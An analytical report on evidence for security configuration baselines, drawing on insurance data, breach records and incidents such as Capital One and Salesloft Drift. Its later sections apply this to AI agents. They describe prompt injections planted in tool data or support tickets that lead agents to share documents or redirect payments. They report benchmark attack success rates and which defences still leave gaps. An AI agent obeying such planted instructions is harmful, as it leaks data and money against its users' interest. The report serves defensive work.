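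Another problem with using the study to judge a baseline is that the database lists flaws in software, so the study was almost bound to find patching the most useful control, with secure configuration second. Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started from breaches and got different results. For *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, they obtained reports on 45 real incidents from a company that manages security for others. They drew a fault tree for each incident, a diagram of the events that had to occur for the attack to succeed, and marked the points where a control could have interrupted it. Secure configuration was applicable in 39 of the 45 incidents, as were firewalls. Patching was applicable in only 19, the fewest of the five controls.

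A control can be applicable to an attack without being sufficient to stop it. Badva and colleagues judged that the scheme's controls alone would have stopped 17 of the 45 attacks when they considered the whole first phase of each attack, and 25 when they considered only the earliest events in that phase. Stopping most of the other attacks would also have required measures outside the scheme, such as staff training or monitoring.

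These judgements were made in hindsight. An investigator who knows the attacker's route can nearly always name a setting that would have blocked it, as in the first section's example of the stranger's PDF. The sample also includes only firms that were breached, so the 45 fault trees would look the same even if thousands of other firms had the same weak settings and were never attacked.

### Joining questionnaires to claims

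Insurance data covers firms that avoided a breach as well as those that had one. DSIT reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy. Comparing organisations with the same policy removes some differences between the groups, but not the most obvious one, which is that the certified organisations chose to get certified or had customers who insisted on it. In DSIT's survey, certified organisations thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. Certification also does not prevent every breach, and *Mind the security gap* notes high-profile compromises at UK organisations that were certified at the time.

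Marsh McLennan had data on individual controls. Its clients fill in a questionnaire with hundreds of questions about their security, and the company matched the answers with a year of US claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. It converted each answer to yes or no and calculated what it calls signal strength:

signal strength = P(claim | control absent) / P(claim | control present)

The ratio is the share of firms without the control that made a claim, divided by the same share for firms with it. A value of 1 means the two groups claimed equally often, and a value of 2 means firms without the control claimed twice as often. "Claims" here include notices of circumstance, in which a firm tells its insurer about an event that caused no insured loss.

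| What the firm said it does | Signal strength | Firms that said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses tools that enforce and redeploy configuration settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Manages local administrator rights with a dedicated tool | 2.92 | 35% |
| Runs advanced security software on its computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Aims to patch high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Sends staff simulated phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
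| Aims to patch critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

The question behind the first row was whether the firm's configuration management tools, such as Group Policy, "enforce and redeploy configuration settings to systems". Marsh files it under "hardening techniques", and people have cited the result as evidence for hardening in general, though the question was narrower. A firm enforcing mediocre settings could answer yes, while a firm that had set up every machine by hand from an excellent benchmark, with nothing to restore the settings afterwards, would have to answer no. The 5.58 therefore reflects the correction of drift at least as much as the content of the baseline.

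The firms also had a reason to answer yes, because Marsh describes its main controls as a minimum requirement for getting cyber insurance. A firm with Group Policy on half of its computers could answer yes in good faith.

### Forty firms and four or five claims

Since 96% of firms had the top control, the ratio depends heavily on the few that didn't. In an invented sample of 1,000 firms, 960 would have the control and 40 wouldn't. If 2% of the 960 made a claim (about 19 claims), a ratio of 5.58 would require a claim rate of about 11% among the other 40, which is four or five claims.

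With four claims the ratio is about 5, and with five it is about 6.3. If only two of the 40 firms had claimed, it would have been 2.5, below the runner-up's score. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the four-claim case runs from about 1.8 to about 14. The runner-up's score would be no more reliable in a sample of this size, because only about four of the 24 claims would come from firms that had that control. In a sample of 10,000 firms with the same rates, the interval for the top control would narrow to roughly 4 to 8, and chance would be a poor explanation for the result.

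Signal strength estimates how much a firm that lacks a control might gain from it, but it doesn't show where most of the losses are. If the top two ratios were entirely causal, getting the last 40 firms to enforce their settings would prevent about four of the 24 claims, while getting the 650 firms without a tool for administrator rights to adopt one would prevent about 13.

### Careful firms and careless ones

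A larger sample would not remove the confounding. By 2020, few firms lacked a tool for enforcing settings, and those without one were probably behind on patching, backups and staffing too. Marsh McLennan tested each control separately and warns that the controls are correlated, so some of the 5.58 figure must be due to whatever else those firms lacked.

Marsh's own results contain hints of this. Patching high-severity flaws within a week scored better than patching critical ones within a week, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. This is probably because only very diligent firms patch the less dangerous flaws so quickly, so the answer identifies diligent firms. Multi-factor sign-in for administrators scored 0.85, meaning that firms requiring it claimed slightly more often. Marsh reads this as no discernible effect, and the extra sign-in step is unlikely to cause claims. But larger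 firms may be more likely to require it, and Woods and Seymour cite an insurance study in which revenue was the best predictor of claims. If firm size can lower a useful control's score below 1, it may also have lowered the score for enforced settings, so the bias does not all run in one direction.

Woods and Seymour give another example from a study of ransomware victims, in which 69% of those with multi-factor sign-in paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without. Multi-factor sign-in doesn't restore encrypted files, so the firms that had it were probably better run and able to recover without paying.

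Good management could explain the whole of Marsh's result, but only if firms with and without the control differed very sharply. For example, if enforcing settings does nothing, and careless firms claim at a rate of 12% and careful ones at 1.8%, the ratio would be about 5.5 if 36 of the 40 firms without the control were careless, compared with 20 of the 960 that have it. A hidden trait can produce a ratio of 5.58 on its own only if it multiplies the claim rate by at least 5.58, so the result, taken at face value, is hard to attribute entirely to carelessness. If the true ratio is nearer 2, as it could be given a small sample, ordinary differences in management would be enough to explain it.

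Marsh McLennan (2023) announced a "direct link" between the controls and reduced risk, but it had shown only a correlation.

### The 2025 follow-up

Marsh repeated the exercise two years later. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) ranks incident planning fifth among the controls, behind network hardening, endpoint detection and response (software that watches each computer for signs of an attack), logging and monitoring, and staff training. Hardening is listed first, so it presumably ranks first. Readers of the coverage could easily miss this. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) puts response planning at the top, and Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) covers the main findings without mentioning hardening.

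The announcement gives no figure for hardening, and its other figures are modest. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Firms using phishing-resistant sign-in methods were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms using other methods. Each additional 25% of computers with endpoint detection was associated with a further 10% decrease, which compounds to about 34% between no coverage and full coverage. For comparison, a signal strength of 5.58 amounts to an 82% lower claim rate.

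We should expect smaller numbers because several of the new comparisons are between firms that have a control and firms that have implemented it better. Risk & Insurance reports that by 2025, 91% of firms had endpoint detection and multi-factor sign-in was close to universal, so simply having these controls no longer distinguishes one firm from another. The endpoint detection result is also better evidence than a yes-or-no comparison because risk fell with each step up in coverage, although well-run firms probably have higher coverage too.

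The oddest result is that firms that rehearsed their response to a breach had fewer breaches, even though rehearsals teach staff what to do after one. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages better habits and stronger controls elsewhere. It may, but the result would look the same if rehearsals did nothing to prevent breaches and well-run firms simply held more rehearsals.

### The case against mandates

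Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, including Marsh's 2023 study. Eleven came from industry and seven from universities. To be included, a study had to compare security measures with outcomes at real organisations facing real attackers. The studies defined their measures differently, so the reviewers couldn't average the effects. Instead, they looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

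Reducing the attack surface (everything an attacker can reach) came first, and the speed of patching came second. Marsh contributed to at least three of the industry studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But there is also support from an academic team that had no access to insurance questionnaires. The team followed the networks of Fortune 500 companies over time and found that the number of open ports, the points at which a network accepts connections from outside, predicted several signs of compromise. Because the team measured the networks, this finding didn't depend on what firms said about themselves.

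In one of the reviewed studies, the number of addresses and domains that web hosting companies managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse among them. Dozens of security indicators explained a further 3%. Much of a firm's exposure comes from how much it does, which configuration settings can't change.

Woods and Seymour conclude that "policy measures that mandate specific controls are unlikely to result in risk reduction". They argue that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has one. Their best example is multi-factor sign-in. Microsoft researchers found that it reduced the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99%, but Marsh found only a small difference when it compared whole firms, even after grouping three questions together. One possible reason for the gap is that firms left some accounts out. Woods and Seymour add that a rule such as "patch everything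 within so many days" would waste a lot of work, since attackers never use most vulnerabilities.

Defenders of baselines can reasonably reply that a baseline specifies the implementation. A firm can satisfy a mandate to "have multi-factor sign-in" badly, whereas a baseline rule names the accounts, the permitted methods and the check that finds forgotten accounts. Several of the differences that mattered in Marsh's 2025 data, such as full coverage of computers and phishing-resistant sign-in methods, can be required by a baseline and checked by a scanner. In the 2023 study, the highest-scoring question was the one closest to asking whether a firm enforces its baseline.

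The conclusion about mandates is also an inference. Woods and Seymour reviewed studies of what firms had in place, and they don't compare firms before and after a mandate. Their advice is meant for governments, which have to write one rule for thousands of firms they can't inspect. A company setting a baseline for its own systems can inspect them and change a rule that turns out to be a nuisance.

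The reply is limited because Marsh's question did not identify which settings firms enforced, and a benchmark may contain several hundred. Woods and Seymour also point out that one study asked broadly about "hardening techniques" while others looked at closing ports or disabling file-sharing, which leaves a firm unsure which steps to take. The federal desktop mandate showed, too, that requiring settings doesn't guarantee they will be in place. On this evidence, an organisation has fairly good reason to enforce whatever baseline it has and to close off what it doesn't use, but little reason to think any particular rule is worth the effort unless the benefit is obvious from how the system works.

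Woods and Seymour ask whether a public body could keep a list of configurations ranked by how strongly they are associated with compromise, similar to the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Their first candidate is remote desktop access left open to the internet.

### What carries over to agents

Part of any agent deployment is ordinary IT. The agent client runs on a machine with an operating system, and the MCP servers are programs that listen for connections and need patches. The evidence on attack surface and patching applies to these parts about as well as to other IT systems. If the support desk's host accepts remote desktop connections from the internet, the risk from that exposure is much the same whether or not the host runs an agent.

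The finding about enforced settings probably also applies to agents, because an agent's settings are spread so widely that somebody can easily loosen one and forget about it. This is an argument by analogy, and no insurer appears to have tested it.

Marsh's 2023 ratios do not apply to prompt injection. They describe attacks in which someone exploited a flaw, stole a password or tricked an employee, and a prompt injection may need none of these. The stranger's PDF relied only on access that the company had already given the support agent. Endpoint detection might not have flagged this, and patching the server would not have stopped the agent's query.

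The evidence on patching can conflict with the advice for agents. Firms that patch quickly have fewer insurance claims, which seems to favour letting the client load the newest version of every MCP server, whereas CIS's MCP guide recommends reviewing new capabilities first. A baseline could reconcile the two by pinning versions and setting a short deadline for reviewing security updates, but nobody has measured how long that deadline should be.

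Much of the existing research would also miss an agent's most important settings. Many of the studies that Woods and Seymour reviewed used external scans, which can find an open port or an outdated mail server. They can't detect that a support agent's account reads every customer record, or that the client shares documents without asking. Insurers would have to ask about scopes and preapprovals specifically in their questionnaires, because nearly every organisation would soon answer yes if asked only whether it has controls on AI agents.

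Even with good questions, researchers will be slow to learn from claims whether baselines work. Suppose that 2% of firms with agents make an agent-related claim each year, and that a good baseline would halve the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year of claims, researchers would need about 2,300 firms with the baseline and 2,300 without it, assigned at random. If firms chose for themselves, the comparison would be less reliable, because careful firms may be both more likely to adopt the baseline and less likely to make a claim anyway. A large company could learn something sooner by introducing its baseline to teams in random order and counting smaller events, such as documents that agents share outside the company without approval. Most of those events would cause no loss, so the company would still have to judge how many prevented events count as much as one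 avoided breach.

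## What breach records say about misconfiguration

Misconfiguration makes up a small share of the breaches that Verizon collects for its annual report, probably 1% or 2% in the 2026 edition. That share covers only cases in which somebody left data open by mistake and that exposure was itself the breach. When an attacker uses a bad setting to get in, analysts normally record hacking, and the setting may not appear in the count. Individual cases are more useful to someone writing a baseline, because investigators sometimes publish enough detail to identify the setting.

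### How Verizon builds its collection

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 22,624 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Its records come from almost a hundred organisations, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. Analysts convert the records into a common vocabulary called VERIS and remove anything that identifies the victim. VERIS defines a breach as the confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party, so a database left open to anyone doesn't count until somebody confirms that an outsider accessed it.

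VERIS sorts the actions in an incident into seven categories: malware, hacking, social engineering, misuse, physical action, error and environmental events. Misconfiguration is one variety of error, and Verizon uses the word narrowly, to mean putting a data store on the internet without appropriate access controls. Security researchers find most of these stores and try to warn the owners. Verizon doesn't know how often someone else had already copied the data.

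This definition of "misconfiguration" is much narrower than a baseline needs. It would exclude the support desk's service account, which can read every customer record.

### Shares and counts

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) shows "miscellaneous errors" falling from 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. Most of these errors do not involve settings. The largest group is misdelivery, or sending data to the wrong recipient, sometimes on paper. Others include losing a device and publishing a private file on a public server.

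| Edition | All breaches | Error breaches | Share of all breaches | Misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5,199 | 512 | 10% | 21% of errors, or about 108 |
| 2024 | 10,626 | 2,671 | 25% | About 10% of errors, or about 270 |
| 2025 | 12,195 | 1,449 | 12% | Second to misdelivery |
| 2026 | 22,624 | 1,750 | 8% | Second to misdelivery |

Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, errors' share of breaches fell by a third even though the number of error breaches rose by 21%, because the total number of breaches nearly doubled. Similarly, Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors* put misconfiguration at 21% of error breaches in the 2023 edition, and Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors* (2024) put it at about 10% and described a downward trend. But the number of misconfiguration breaches had risen from about 108 to about 270.

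The shares and counts are weak evidence of whether people are making fewer mistakes. Error breaches rose fivefold between the 2023 and 2024 editions, and Verizon attributed the increase partly to new contributors. When the number fell again, Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) attributed that to a change in contributors too, "not a miraculous lack of people making mistakes". A single contributor that handles many misdirected hospital letters could shift the whole series. Verizon's margin of error for breaches, at most 0.9 percentage points, reflects random sampling and doesn't account for changes in contributors.

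Verizon's 2026 edition ranks misconfiguration second among errors but doesn't state its share in the text. If its share was between 10% and 21%, as in earlier editions, there were between 175 and 370 misconfiguration breaches, or about 1% to 2% of all breaches. Even if misconfiguration had nearly matched misdelivery, the top-ranked error, and there had been no other errors, it would have accounted for under 4% of all breaches.

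### Capital One and the missing setting

In March 2019, an intruder copied records on about 106 million customers and applicants from storage that Capital One, a US bank, rented from Amazon Web Services. According to the FBI's criminal complaint of July 2019, a misconfigured firewall in front of the bank's web applications let commands from outside reach a server that should have been closed to them. The intruder used this to obtain the credentials of the firewall's own account, then used that account to list more than 700 storage folders and copy data from those it had permission to read. The bank found out in July, when a stranger emailed to say that some of its data appeared to be on GitHub.

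A misconfigured firewall let the intruder in, and the permissions on the firewall's account determined how much the intruder could take. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. A firewall has little need to read credit card applications, and according to the complaint, this account did not normally list storage folders at all. If the bank had limited the account to what the firewall needed, the same break-in would have exposed far less. Encryption didn't help, because the access the intruder gained also decrypted the data.

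VERIS classifies the case as hacking by an external actor. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) gives almost the same situation as an example. If an insider's unintentional misconfiguration leaves an application vulnerable and somebody else breaches it, analysts do not list the insider as an actor. The rule is reasonable, since an investigator could find somebody's oversight behind almost any breach. But it means that one of the best-known misconfigurations of the past decade would not be counted as an insider's error. Verizon suggested in 2024 that this way of classifying breaches might explain part of the apparent decline in misconfiguration. Criminals may now use the tools that researchers once used to find open databases, and when they steal the data, analysts record the case as hacking.

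MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue doesn't cover unintentional errors. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS Methodology*, which matches VERIS categories to ATT&CK techniques, therefore leaves out errors altogether. An organisation that chooses its safeguards from an ATT&CK mapping will find nothing there about an employee or agent sending a file to the wrong customer with no attacker involved.

### Weak settings are everywhere

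Assuming that bad settings cause most breaches would go too far. In *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), CIS comes close to this. It cites Verizon as finding that 83% of "privilege escalation incidents" involved no software vulnerability, and concludes that attackers often rely on misconfigurations, excessive permissions and stolen credentials. CIS adds that its benchmarks were built to solve this.

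Verizon makes the more limited claim that 83% of incidents, in a subset with enough technical detail, did not include exploiting a vulnerability to gain higher privileges. That 83% can include attackers who used a stolen administrator password or never needed higher privileges, so it does not measure misconfiguration. Just before giving this figure, Verizon says that such exploitation appeared in 9% of incidents, which would leave 91% without it.

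Verizon's contributors also supplied the results of configuration checks on desktops and servers, using CIS Benchmarks to define what counts as a configuration setting. Of the devices assessed, 97% failed the check on how many wrong passwords lock an account, and 90% failed the check that passwords must have at least 15 characters. Some of the lockout failures may be deliberate, because a strict limit has drawbacks.

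When failure rates are this high, it is hard to attribute a breach to the setting. If almost every organisation has the weak value, almost every breached organisation will have it too, whether or not it made any difference. To show that a setting matters, an investigator needs either a comparison with organisations that had a better value or an account of how the attacker exploited the weak one. Breach records rarely include such comparisons, but the theft of Salesloft's tokens came close to providing one.

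### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. (The name has nothing to do with configuration drift.) Salesloft, the company behind it, offered connectors between Drift and other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases. Each connector used an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program act in another without a password. Accounts published by Salesloft and by Google's threat intelligence team in August and September 2025 give the sequence:

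1. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code from it.
2. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connectors.
3. From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export data from the Salesforce systems of Drift's customers, then searched the data for passwords and access keys.
4. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

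Google's team estimated that more than 700 organisations were affected. One was Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, where attackers stole the text of customer support cases. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them. Customers and staff had put secrets into support tickets, which the connector could read.

The intruder also tried a stolen token on Okta, which sells sign-in services. The attempt failed because Okta had set its Salesforce system to accept the connection only from listed network addresses, and the intruder's address was not on the list. Okta called this restriction the most important control in preventing a breach.

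The same intruder used the same kind of token on the same service within days, and one setting changed the result. Okta had an interest in publicising this, and a single failed attempt is a small sample, but the way the setting worked is clear enough that the argument for it doesn't depend on statistics. The setting also takes little effort to apply, though it requires the vendor to use fixed addresses. It would not have stopped an intruder who sent the queries from Drift's own servers.

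Narrower permissions would have helped the companies that lost data. A chat agent that collects the names of potential customers may need to create records in Salesforce, but it rarely needs to export years of support cases.

Verizon found third-party involvement in 48% of the breaches in its 2026 report, and suppliers can be slow to fix their settings. When contributors to the report examined suppliers' cloud accounts, half the findings on multi-factor sign-in were resolved within a month, but it took almost eight months to resolve half of those on weak passwords and permission misconfigurations. A company that relies on its suppliers' settings may be exposed for most of a year, so its own baseline has to limit what a stolen connector token can do.

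The intrusion did not require an attack on Drift's language model, and the tokens would have been just as useful to the intruder if Drift had been an ordinary web form.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, 2026). According to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, the attackers spent months preparing the operation, set up sham job interviews, and hijacked one of Binance's AI tools.

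In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the victim's AI tool was the only new element of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI.

The settings that matter in such a case determine what the tool can do. A hijacked tool can do damage because its credentials cover too much, or because it can take serious actions without a person's approval. Narrowing the credentials' scope fixes the first problem, and removing the preapproval fixes the second, so anyone drawing a rule from the theft would have to know which applied at Binance. An agent baseline would do nothing about the sham interviews, which call for training and rules on staff devices.

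Segal's distinction also helps in interpreting the many reports of attacks "using AI", most of which are about the attacker's tools. Verizon used data from Anthropic and others to examine the techniques for which attackers had sought AI help in developing malware and other tools. The median technique already appeared in 55 known pieces of malware, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved rare techniques. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that these data come from 2025, before the latest models.

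The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view of much more recent attacks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. The agency judged the attacks to be faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This is an expert judgement, not backed by a test that outsiders can examine. It suggests that the growth of AI-assisted hacking is a reason to apply existing baselines properly, including on the machines that host agents, but it has less bearing on how the agent itself should be configured.

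### What breached organisations report about their AI

IBM's annual study of breach costs includes questions about the victims' own AI systems. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the 2026 study, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. It covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). Each breach involved between 2,590 and 115,380 records (Security Management, *Threat Actors Embrace AI*, 2026), so the study excludes breaches as large as Capital One's.

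More than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The two most common causes were cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads and compromised plug-ins, applications or programming interfaces, at 27% each. If those are shares of roughly 120 organisations, each amounts to about 33. Both are weaknesses in the systems around a model, the parts a baseline can set most firmly.

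Security Management reports that 92% of organisations in the study with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls, and that 40% of organisations used any access controls on AI models and data. If both figures describe the same sample and the same controls, and 20% of the sample had an AI-related breach, about 31% of organisations without the controls had a breach, compared with 4% of those with them.

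That would be a larger ratio than any in Marsh's insurance data, and there is more reason to doubt it. An organisation that has just lost data through an AI system is unlikely to describe its controls as proper. Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach of some kind, so the comparison does not cover organisations that avoided one. "AI models or applications" also includes far more than agents with tools, and an access control on a model's training data does not limit what an agent can do with a customer database.

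IBM put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, and at $6 million when the attacker had used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation or malware. Security Management's headline wrongly gives $6 million as the average for all breaches. Neither figure measures the cost of a badly configured agent.

Sophos, a security company, surveyed 5,000 IT and security leaders about breaches involving accounts and credentials. Security Management (2026) reports that 71% had suffered at least one in the previous year. Weak management of non-human identities, the accounts and keys that software uses, was a cause in 40.6% of cases. The failings included credentials that never change, keys stored in code and service accounts that nobody owned any more. The support desk's service account, whose credentials never expire, would be an example.

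The percentages for the survey's seven causes add up to about 247%, so respondents chose two or three each on average, and one breach could count under several causes. The 40.6% is therefore the share of respondents who considered these credentials part of the problem. Security Management's headline mentions AI agents, but the category also includes accounts that run backups and keys that link ordinary programs. Two other answers relate more closely to agent connectors: 35.7% cited a lack of visibility into the access they had granted to external applications, and 30.8% cited a lack of control over it. CISA's rule on user consent addresses both. Only 11% of organisations said they continually rotated or audited the credentials that software uses.

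### How analysts would record an agent breach

If the attack using the stranger's PDF in the support desk example appeared in next year's data, an analyst would probably record an external actor who used hacking to obtain personal data. VERIS defines social engineering as the manipulation of people, so it is unclear whether tricking a model would qualify as that instead. Either way, the settings that made the theft possible, such as the preapproval for sharing documents, would count as contributory at most.

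Verizon could therefore report hardly any agent misconfigurations even if they were contributing to thousands of breaches, so a low figure in the next few editions would not be evidence that default settings are safe. Breach reports also take time to add categories. IBM notes in its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* that cloud misconfiguration was not a category ten years earlier.

For now, breach records can support a rule for agents when an investigator has shown how the attacker used the setting that the rule covers. The Capital One breach supports narrow permissions on service accounts, and Okta's experience supports restricting where a connector's token will work. An organisation can't use the records to estimate how likely its agent is to cause a breach, or which of two rules would prevent more breaches, because nobody counts the agents that run with the same settings without a breach.

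An organisation can keep better records of its own by listing, for each incident or near miss, the settings that would have stopped it or limited the damage, their values at the time, and the values the baseline required. If a setting's two values differ, it had drifted and the organisation needs better enforcement; if they match, the baseline was too loose. Recording the same settings for agents that had no incident would supply the comparison the public collections lack.

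## Permissions: controlled tests of limiting what an agent can do

In controlled tests, researchers can give an agent the same tasks and attacks with and without a restriction, a comparison that breach records don't provide. In most of these tests, code that refuses tool calls the task doesn't need cut the success rate of prompt injections from 40–50% to less than 10%. The agents also finished fewer ordinary tasks, with completion rates falling by anywhere from 3 to more than 30 percentage points.

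### The settings

Eight settings determine most of what an agent can do with its access.

| Setting | Loose value | Tight value |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One service account for all requests | The agent's own identity, with only the access that the current request justifies |
| Read or write | Both, everywhere | Read only, except for named records |
| Scope | Everything any task might need | What the current task needs |
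| Credential lifetime | No expiry | Expires when the task ends |
| Preapproval | A whole class of actions, such as any database query | Named actions that are easy to undo |
| Human approval | A few actions, chosen by habit | Every action that sends data out or is hard to undo |
| Sandboxing | The agent can reach whatever its user can | The agent can reach listed folders and addresses |
| Authorisation check | Once, at start-up | On every call |

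The Australian Signals Directorate wants each agent to have its own identity, while Hardy's argument supports using the access of whoever made the request. An agent can do both if it signs in as itself and receives a separate credential for each request. On a support desk, that credential should grant only the access needed for the open ticket, not the support worker's own access, which extends to every customer's record.

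Each setting helps against some attacks and not others. An expiry date shortens the useful life of a stolen credential, but it doesn't stop a prompt injection that acts during the session, while the credential still works. Sandboxing means running a program in an enclosed environment that exposes only chosen files and network addresses. It protects the machine, but not a database that the agent reaches through an approved connector. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about email, noting that if the sandbox lets mail out, an injected instruction can make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message.

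The choice between read and write access matters more than it did when MCP was new. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a study of 177,436 MCP tools, in which the share that can change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. An administrator who accepts every tool a server offers will therefore usually grant some write access.

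### Testing with fixed attacks and new ones

Most of the evidence comes from a standard set of tests called *AgentDojo* (2024). It gives an agent a task in a simulated bank, office, travel service or Slack workspace, and plants an attacker's instruction in the data its tools return. Researchers measure how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly despite one, and how often it carries out the attacker's goal.

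Testing with a fixed list of attacks soon makes models look more secure than they are. In January 2025, NIST reported a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, in which the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded in 81% of cases against the same agent.

*AutoDojo* (2026) automates the writing of new attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. A filter called PIGuard cut that to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, and the generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Generated attacks succeeded more often when the user left the choice of action to the agent, as a request such as "deal with this ticket" does. In banking tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, they succeeded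 in 66.7% of such cases, compared with 13.9% when the user had specified the task fully.

Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection attacks in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The rates have fallen quickly, but they vary a lot with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on. In a browser, the rate was 31% before safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios against Opus 5, which followed in July 2026. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes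 the model as similar to Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported.

Although no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence, if the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters. The scenarios also weren't drawn from any particular company's support tickets.

### Why a low rate is not enough

An attacker can usually try again, since opening another support ticket costs nothing. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then:

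1 − (1 − p)^n

(1 − p) is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n attempts fail. If p is 1% and the attacker makes 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

Readers can check the independence assumption against two published sets of results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for that model, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 when it controlled a graphical interface without safeguards.

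| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula works well at 10 attempts but greatly overestimates at 100 or more, although 63% is still much higher than 4.7%. It probably overestimates because some scenarios are easy for the attacker and others are nearly impossible, so attempts at a hard one tend to fail together. Even if attempts within each scenario are independent, a mix of easy and hard scenarios always gives a lower total than the formula does with the average rate. An attacker who learns from each failure would raise the total.

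Readers also need to check whether an attack success rate is a share of attacks or of environments. Anthropic reported that better safeguards had cut the rate for Opus 4.5 in a browser from 8.0% to 1.4%. The 1.4% is a share of attacks, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, so the share of environments in which at least one attack worked could be much higher.

If attempts are independent, the best recent figure, a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, implies a rate of about 0.13% per attempt, and an attacker who opened 1,000 tickets would have a 74% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, but a company that receives thousands of tickets a month should assume that its agent will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions.

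### Refusing calls outside the model

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested restricting an agent to the functions its task needs. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to everything else on a machine. Each agent ran in its own compartment, and the kernel refused any call that the compartment didn't have permission to make.

Across 249 attack cases, each run three times, attack success fell from 48% to 7% with the restriction in place. The model could still see the full list of functions and attempted 2,095 forbidden calls, all of which the kernel refused. Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. The restriction stopped 73% of those attacks, so most of its protection doesn't depend on the model resisting them.

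Every attack that succeeded used functions the task needed. About half paid the attacker through the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill. Permission to call that function doesn't restrict who receives the money.

Rules that limit the details of a tool call can close some of that gap. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each rule names a tool and the values it will accept, such as Slack messages to Alice only. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary code then checks whether each change would allow anything new. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect at once, and the rest need approval. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user.

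Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran Progent themselves on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using a smaller open-weight model. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%. Of the 16 attacks that still worked, 12 occurred in two tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file; in the other, to pay a bill "like last month". Neither request named the recipient's account, so Progent lacked the information to write a rule about it.

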